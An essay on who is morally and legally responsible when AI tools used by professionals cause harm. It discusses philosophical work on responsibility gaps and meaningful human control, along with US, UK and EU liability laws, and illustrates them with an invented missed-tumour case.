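Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But participants rated a crash that nobody could have prevented, so none of them had a meaningful choice in that video. Those with several options still felt more responsible for it. They may have thought another button would have worked, or they may have been used to making real decisions in the earlier videos. Either way, feeling responsible is poor evidence that someone could have prevented the harm.

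An employer could exploit this by giving staff a menu of options that makes no practical difference. Faas and colleagues agree with earlier work that such pseudo-choices should not satisfy the AI Act. Participants could also reject every action, which solved nothing, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were not trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might respond differently. Still, the benefits officer whose manager sets her a daily quota probably has no real power to reject a flag if she has 30 seconds for each case and no access to the claimant's file.

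### Responsibility gaps

Sometimes an AI system causes harm even though nobody behaves badly. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system carefully, trains its doctors and monitors the results, and deaths fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 patients. The system saves 11 patients who would have died under the old method, but three others die because of mistakes the old method would not have made. Nobody could have predicted which three, and using the system was the right decision. It is hard to see whom their families could fairly blame.

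In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Machines that learn change their behaviour in ways that neither can predict, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold either responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

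In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined one that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets. The commander did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the weapon would make no sense. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone we can justly hold responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

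These arguments apply less often to professional users, because a person usually decides whether to act on the output. The benefits officer's program doesn't stop anyone's payments without her approval. There can still be a responsibility gap when she has good reason to rely on the program and its error was not foreseeable.

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates any such gap. He pointed out that responsibility takes several forms and argued that our practices are flexible enough to deal with new technologies. He is right that the hospital can still owe the three families an explanation and a promise to investigate. But Matthias worried mainly about whether anyone could fairly be blamed, and an explanation from a blameless hospital doesn't resolve that worry.

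Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who believe in responsibility gaps need to say more clearly when they occur and why they would be bad. We already accept that someone can die in surgery without anybody being at fault, and we don't conclude that surgeons should stop operating. The three deaths in the hospital example could be accidents in the same sense, in which case calling them a gap adds little.

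A company would be to blame for deliberately choosing an opaque system so that nobody could trace blame to it, as some might. A company that never tested its system is also at fault. Many apparent gaps in responsibility would probably close if people investigated who chose the system, what they knew and what they could have found out. In the Horizon case, the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew, though the case could have looked like one in which a complicated system failed and nobody was to blame.

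### Taking responsibility without fault

People sometimes think that somebody should answer for a harm even when nobody is to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell him that he was not to blame, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander.

In 2022, Maximilian Kiener built on the idea of coming forward. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, and asked whether people can close them by choice. He proposed that taking responsibility can work in a similar way to a patient's consent, which permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be wrong. Even after the harm has happened, a hospital's medical director can make herself answerable for it by saying that she will answer for it. She then owes the families an explanation,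 although she did nothing wrong.

Kiener rejected an earlier and stronger proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who wanted military commanders to accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons did. One reason to prefer Kiener's version is that an innocent person can volunteer to explain what happened and keep that promise, but can't become guilty of a murder by volunteering to go to prison for it.

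Trystan Goetze, also writing in 2022, thinks that the people who design AI systems ought to take responsibility for them, as parents do for what their children do. In his view, designers are too closely connected to their systems to treat the harm as someone else's concern. This is more demanding than Kiener's proposal, because Goetze holds that designers should take responsibility, not just that they can. It is also harder to apply when thousands of people have worked on a model. An engineer who improved its grammar has a weaker connection to a wrong diagnosis than the executive who decided to sell it to hospitals.

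The main objection to both proposals is that the wrong person may come forward, or nobody may. A junior doctor who needs a good reference may agree to answer for a system that her department head chose. If taking responsibility works like consent, pressure should weaken it too, so her agreement would not count for much. Whoever comes forward also needs to know enough to answer. A medical director who has never seen the system's error rates can apologise, but she can't explain to the families why the hospital thought the risk was acceptable.

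RICS already uses a version of this idea. It requires a named surveyor to accept responsibility for using an AI output, so clients know in advance whom to ask. The fairness of this requirement depends on whether the surveyor was free to refuse the output and had the information needed to judge it.

### Someone in the chain who understands

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven would prevent the problem by limiting which systems people use. Their theory of meaningful human control began in the debate about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain its two conditions. People and AI systems that work together must meet both:

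- **Tracking.** What they do must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or interacts with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and how it might affect the world.

The tracing requirement here concerns who understands the system. Meeting it makes it easier to follow blame back to an earlier choice, which is a separate requirement.

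Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss an imaginary employer who has job applicants record video interviews. An AI system scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and the employer invites everyone above a certain score to the next round. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The employer hopes the system will make the workforce more diverse, but its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The system may therefore favour applicants who resemble the people already there. If so, it fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the employer's reason for using it. If nobody involved has noticed the problem, it probably fails the tracing condition too.

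This view is useful because an organisation can apply it before anyone is hurt. The organisation can ask who understands the system, and leave the system switched off if nobody does. The view also doesn't require every user to be an expert. A recruiter can rely on a colleague who has studied the system, as long as she knows her own part, such as which applications to send to that colleague.

However, requiring a "proper" technical understanding is vague. If it means understanding the mechanism in detail, it rules out every large language model, because even their developers understand only part of what happens inside them. It would also rule out a life-saving diagnostic system, however well researchers had tested it. An example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues supports a more modest reading. They say that someone supervising an automated car would lack the necessary understanding if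 they didn't know the traffic rules, but they don't say that the supervisor must understand the car's neural network. Knowing where a system fails and whom it could hurt would be enough in most cases, and some people can meet that standard.

Requiring only one person to understand the system is also too weak. Staff at Fujitsu knew about bugs in Horizon, but that didn't help a subpostmaster who couldn't reach them. The person who understands the system must be able to act on that knowledge or pass it to someone who will. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly address this by adding that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They would also have designers define in advance the situations in which a system may operate, based on what is morally acceptable as well as what is technically possible. The benefits program, for example, might be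 allowed to choose which claims an officer reads first but not to stop anyone's payments.

In a large organisation, the officer, her manager and a technical specialist could meet these conditions together. A lawyer in sole practice has no such colleagues, so the person who understands the tool may work for the company that sells it. If the company won't tell her where the tool fails, on this view she may use it only for work that she can check herself.

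## How laws move responsibility to employers and makers

It is unfair to blame people for what they could not have known, but the law can still make somebody pay. A legislature can hold a company liable for harm its product causes even if nobody was careless, and it can protect a user who merely trusted a tool. These laws rest on very different assumptions about how well users understand AI systems.

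### Warning the professional

American courts normally expect the maker of a dangerous product to warn the people it might hurt. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the learned intermediary doctrine lets the maker warn the doctor instead. A maker that gives the doctor adequate information has met its duty to warn, even if the patient never hears of the risk. Courts allow this because patients cannot get the drug without a doctor, who is better placed to weigh the risk for each of them.

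The doctrine assumes that a doctor can use a warning to make a better decision. That works for lithium, because a doctor who knows the risk of poisoning can order blood tests. But if an AI company warns only that its program "may produce errors", the doctor cannot tell which patients to worry about. A court could find such a warning inadequate, but courts have not settled whether, or how far, the doctrine covers diagnostic AI.

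A maker that gave a poor warning can still avoid liability, because the patient must usually show that a better warning would have changed what happened. In many states, the claim fails if the doctor would have gone ahead anyway. California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in 2024 in *Himes v. Somatics*, a case about electroconvulsive therapy. A patient in California can also win by showing that the doctor would have told them about the stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment. The ruling is little help to patients whose scans a program reads in the background, because nobody asks them to agree to its use.

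In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed applying similar logic to AI developers. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, clients could not sue a developer over errors its product made while a licensed professional was using it to serve them. In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product:

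- a model card, which describes the training data, the tests, the results, the intended uses and the limitations
- the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any that the user cannot normally see

It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and typical failures. Reckless developers would get no protection.

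The bill's findings state that professionals must "understand the capabilities and limitations of the tools they employ". This means they must know how reliable the tool is, which the published documents are supposed to make possible. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) adds that professionals keep the legal duty to verify the tool's outputs.

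The RISE Act would protect makers much more than the learned intermediary doctrine does. Under the doctrine, a patient whose doctor was fully warned can still sue the maker over a bad design. Under the bill, a developer that honestly described a bad design would be immune from that claim too, and the injured person could sue only the professional.

The bill also has a gap where users most need information, because developers must document only *known* limitations. A developer that never tests its product on a group of patients does not know how badly it performs for them. The model card would partly fill this gap, because it must describe the developer's tests at least as rigorously as competitors describe theirs. But that standard is easy to meet if no competitor reports results by group.

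Another weakness is that a developer has 30 days after releasing a new version to revise its documents. A developer that releases a new version every month could keep its immunity even if its documents always described the previous one.

Congress has not passed the RISE Act, which was to take effect on 1 December 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill in a Senate committee in June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is passed first.

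### Immunity and the handover rule

Britain has protected the user instead. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the government can authorise a car to drive itself in specified places and conditions. A person who sits within reach of the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, frees that person from liability for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or jumping a red light.

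This immunity assumes that the user-in-charge understands almost nothing and is not watching. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to step in if needed. It would make little sense to punish someone for missing something the law said they need not look for.

Parliament in effect wrote a version of the epistemic condition into traffic law by keeping the user-in-charge responsible for matters within their knowledge. They must still be sober and licensed. They commit an offence if they switch on the self-driving feature when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. But they keep the immunity if the government has suspended the authorisation and they could not reasonably have known.

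The hardest moment is when the car needs the person back. Suppose a car is authorised only for motorways and its exit is approaching. It issues a "transition demand", which starts a period for taking over. The government must set requirements, as far as reasonably practicable, to ensure that:

- any lawful user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including those with disabilities
- the period is long enough to prepare for driving and then take control
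- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another alert when the period ends
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over

The immunity ends when the period does, even if the person is still asleep. They remain protected, however, if the car breaches its requirements in responding to them, for example by stopping dead in the fast lane. Someone who takes over in time is also protected if the car has already put them in a hopeless position and they drive as well as a careful driver could.

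These rules address Elish's complaint about how much time autopilots give pilots to take over. Under the British rules, a car must give the person enough time to take over and be designed to handle cases where the person fails to do so.

The rule depends on the car detecting that it is near its limits. A car that misreads a junction without detecting the error issues no demand, though the user-in-charge stays immune. Proof could be a bigger problem, because a person who relies on the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's records, so a driver could depend on a company's data much as the subpostmasters depended on Horizon's. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share such data.

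The government must also ensure that every authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. A separate Act of 2018 requires the car's insurer to pay the victims of an accident that the car caused while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault.

The section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that defines the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law, according to an annotated copy. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. No equivalent of the user-in-charge exists for doctors or lawyers. To create one for radiology, a regulator would have to authorise a program to read certain scans alone, and the program would have to hand back the scans it could not read.

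### Easier proof in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable without fault if a defective product injures someone. This liability does not depend on what users understand. The directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, but a correction in May changed the date.)

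Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to a recital (a passage explaining a law's purpose) published by the Council of the European Union, manufacturers cannot escape liability by warning of every conceivable side effect. The recital also treats some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court could apply the same reasoning to a radiologist who stops looking closely after a program has been right for months. Unlike American makers, European ones mostly cannot pass responsibility for a risk to the doctor by describing it well.

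An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For an opaque system this could be impossible, so the directive helps in two ways. First, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. Second, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

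- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use
- proof is excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely

In the last situation, the court can presume the causal link on the same terms. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's inner workings to qualify. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

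The user's mistakes don't reduce what the victim can recover from the manufacturer. If a defective program and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer owes the patient the full amount. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of that amount from the doctor or hospital under national law. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the claim.

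The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Financial loss alone does not count (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). April, the rejected job applicant, could not use the directive, nor could the client who bought an office building because of a bad lease summary.

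Manufacturers are also still not liable if the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control, a defence that suits opaque systems. It might protect a company that tested thoroughly and missed a bizarre failure, but not one that skipped an obvious test. Member States may remove the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

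### Late states and a missing directive

Each Member State must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

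The delay matters to victims because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law. A patient in a state that missed the deadline could ask the courts to read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for the delay, but neither is as good as a claim against the manufacturer.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to a text reproduced by EU Monitor, the Product Liability Directive covers defective products and mainly helps individuals, whereas the withdrawn proposal covered claims based on anyone's fault, for any type of damage or victim. It could have helped a company that lost money because another firm used an AI system carelessly. Such claims now depend on each country's ordinary negligence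 law.

Professional users and their clients lost less than this suggests. According to a policy brief by cep, a European think tank, the proposal did not apply when an AI system only provided information for a decision. It would therefore not have covered a radiologist who reads a program's output and then decides for herself, or April's claim, since Herbert made the final decision.

The withdrawal also left unanswered two questions about training raised in a paper from the Council of the European Union: whether the AI Act's literacy duty was meant to protect victims directly, and whether the new directive should mention that duty. If the directive had mentioned it, claims against an employer that failed to train its staff might have been easier to prove.

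Politicians disagree about whether to try again. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One of them compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone blames the manufacturer. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mostly sets rules for companies to follow before anyone is hurt, and fines go to the authorities, so they don't compensate injured patients.

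### Dividing fault between driver and maker

Courts can also divide responsibility between the user and the maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

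McGee's mistake resembles that of many professionals, although he was not using the car for work. He knew he was supposed to watch the road, but he testified that he had thought the system would help if he made a mistake, and that he felt it had failed him. According to a trial report on Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, the victims' lawyers argued that the word "Autopilot" misled people about a system that only assisted drivers. Tesla replied that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day and that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

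In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Since that share was 33% of the total, the jury must have valued the losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

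Dividing fault lets a jury find that a driver was careless and that the maker encouraged it. But in Florida each party generally pays only its own share. McGee had already settled with the victims, and few private drivers could pay two-thirds of $129 million. The more a jury blames an individual user, the less the victims are likely to receive. Under the European directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims full compensation.

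The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This reason is weak because punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, and the driver's larger share of the fault doesn't show that Tesla behaved any better. To award them, the jury had to find conduct amounting to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible, is more relevant.

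The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems like Tesla's, but it died in committee on 13 March, according to Electrek.

The case also shows that the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on who holds the evidence. The victims' lawyers said Tesla had hidden or lost data from the seconds before the crash, which their own expert then recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Victims with less money for experts might never have seen the data.

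### Making the employer pay

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. This gives the victim somebody who can afford to pay and the employer a reason to choose and supervise its staff well.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay only if an employee was at fault. An AI system is not an employee, so its error does not count as an employee's fault. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that experts have tested a program thoroughly, and a doctor reasonably believes this. If the program is wrong, the doctor has a good excuse, so the patient has no vicarious claim against the hospital. The patient would have to prove that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the program. The AI Act's duties on deployers could help show what a careful hospital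 does.

Hospitals can also avoid vicarious liability if the doctor is not their employee, and many American doctors are independent contractors. But courts sometimes hold the hospital liable anyway if it let patients believe the doctor worked for it.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, makers, employers and users who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

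AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A company that can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself can therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, which is often the same defense in a form the law allows. The law is more useful against employers who use a system as a scapegoat than against the problem Matthias described, in which the output really was unforeseeable.

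### One missed tumour

An invented case shows how differently these devices work. A company sells hospitals a program that looks for tumours in chest scans. In the company's tests, the program found 94% of the tumours, but the tests included nobody whose lungs were scarred by tuberculosis. In patients with such scarring, it finds only 60%. The company gives the 94% figure in its documents but does not mention that the tests left anyone out.

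A radiologist employed by a hospital has read the documents. The program clears the scan of a patient called Daniel, who has such scars. She glances at the scan and agrees. A year later, doctors find that Daniel had a tumour, which has since spread. His losses come to $1 million.

Responsibility depends largely on whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour without the program. The table shows how each legal device would apply to the same events, assuming that a program properly tested and trained on scarred lungs would have found the tumour.

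| Device | If a careful radiologist would have seen it | If she would have missed it too | What the radiologist had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary doctrine | The maker has no shield, so it and the radiologist may both pay | Perhaps nobody on a warning claim, since a warning might have changed nothing | The limits the maker disclosed |
| RISE Act, if passed | The radiologist alone, if the maker keeps its immunity | Nobody, if the maker keeps its immunity | The documented limits, and how to verify the output |
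| British-style immunity, extended to medicine | The company behind the program, or an insurer | The same | Whether the program had handed the scan back |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker, in full | The maker, in full | Nothing, for this claim |
| Shared fault | The maker and radiologist, in the jury's proportions | Probably the maker alone, if its testing was careless | Whatever a jury thinks a careful radiologist would know |
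| Vicarious liability | The hospital, for the radiologist's share | Nobody, unless the hospital was itself careless | The same as under negligence |
| AB 316 | No change to anyone's share | No change | Nothing new |

The devices differ most clearly in the second column. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the question is whether better information would have led to a better decision. If no careful radiologist could have seen the tumour, the maker can say that a warning would not have helped. Daniel would have to show that a warning would have led his radiologist to order another kind of scan. Under the European directive, the question is whether the product itself was safe enough, and a safer program would have found the tumour. Daniel could get a court order for the maker's test records and see that they included nobody like him.

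Under the RISE Act, the maker would argue that it had documented every limitation it knew of. Daniel would argue that it knew which patients it had left out and should have included this in its model card. He would have the better argument, but winning it would only remove the maker's immunity. He would still have to win his claim under ordinary state law.

If a jury divided the fault 60 to 40 between the maker and the radiologist, the maker would owe $600,000 and she would owe $400,000, which the hospital would pay as her employer. The hospital might also owe something for its own carelessness, because it could have asked the maker which patients it had tested the system on. RICS already expects surveying firms to ask their suppliers such questions.

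None of these legal mechanisms would require the radiologist to understand the program's network. Even so, she knew that scars can hide a tumour, and she could see scars on the scan. If she had asked whether the 94% figure applied to patients like Daniel, she would have had a reason to look again.

### Whether users would become less careful

People who oppose moving liability to makers worry that users will stop paying attention, because users have less to lose by trusting the machine if somebody else always pays. Tesla told a court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops.

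Suppose a second look at a scan costs $40 of a radiologist's time and catches one extra tumour in every 10,000 scans. If a missed tumour costs $1 million, each second look prevents an average of $100 in losses, so she should take it. But if she expects to bear only a third of the loss, the look saves her about $33, less than the $40 it costs, and she has a financial reason to skip it.

The same reasoning applies to the maker. Suppose testing the program on scarred lungs would cost $2 million and prevent five other missed tumours, which would cause $5 million in losses. A maker that expects to bear two-thirds of those losses would test, because testing would save it about $3.3 million in liability. A maker that expects to bear one-third would save only about $1.7 million, less than the cost of testing, so it would not test. A maker with complete immunity would save nothing in liability, so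 its reason to test would have to be its reputation.

If the maker bears two-thirds of the responsibility, it will therefore test the program, but the radiologist won't take a second look. Putting two-thirds on the radiologist gets the second look but not the testing. An even split would make both worthwhile with these figures, but jurors don't choose percentages with that in mind. A court could do better by treating the two duties separately, holding the maker responsible for failures that testing would have found and the radiologist for those that only a second look would have caught.

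Liability may also do little to make users more careful. Most doctors have insurance that pays their damages, and they have other reasons to be careful, such as concern for their patients and the risk of losing their licences. In a 2020 review in JAMA, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most studies detected no link between greater malpractice risk and better care. Fear of liability can also lead doctors to take the wrong precautions, such as reporting everything the AI flags.

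Most of these laws also leave the user's own duties in place. The European directive does not stop Daniel from suing the hospital for negligence, and AB 316 shields nobody from liability. Only the British immunity lets people stop watching, and it applies only after the government has decided that the car is safe without their attention.

The worry about carelessness applies more to hospitals than to individual doctors. A hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and it saves money when she reads them faster. If the maker pays for every missed tumour, the hospital has less reason to give her time for a second look, even if she wants to take one. That is a good reason to let a maker that has compensated a patient recover part of the money from a hospital that rushed its staff.
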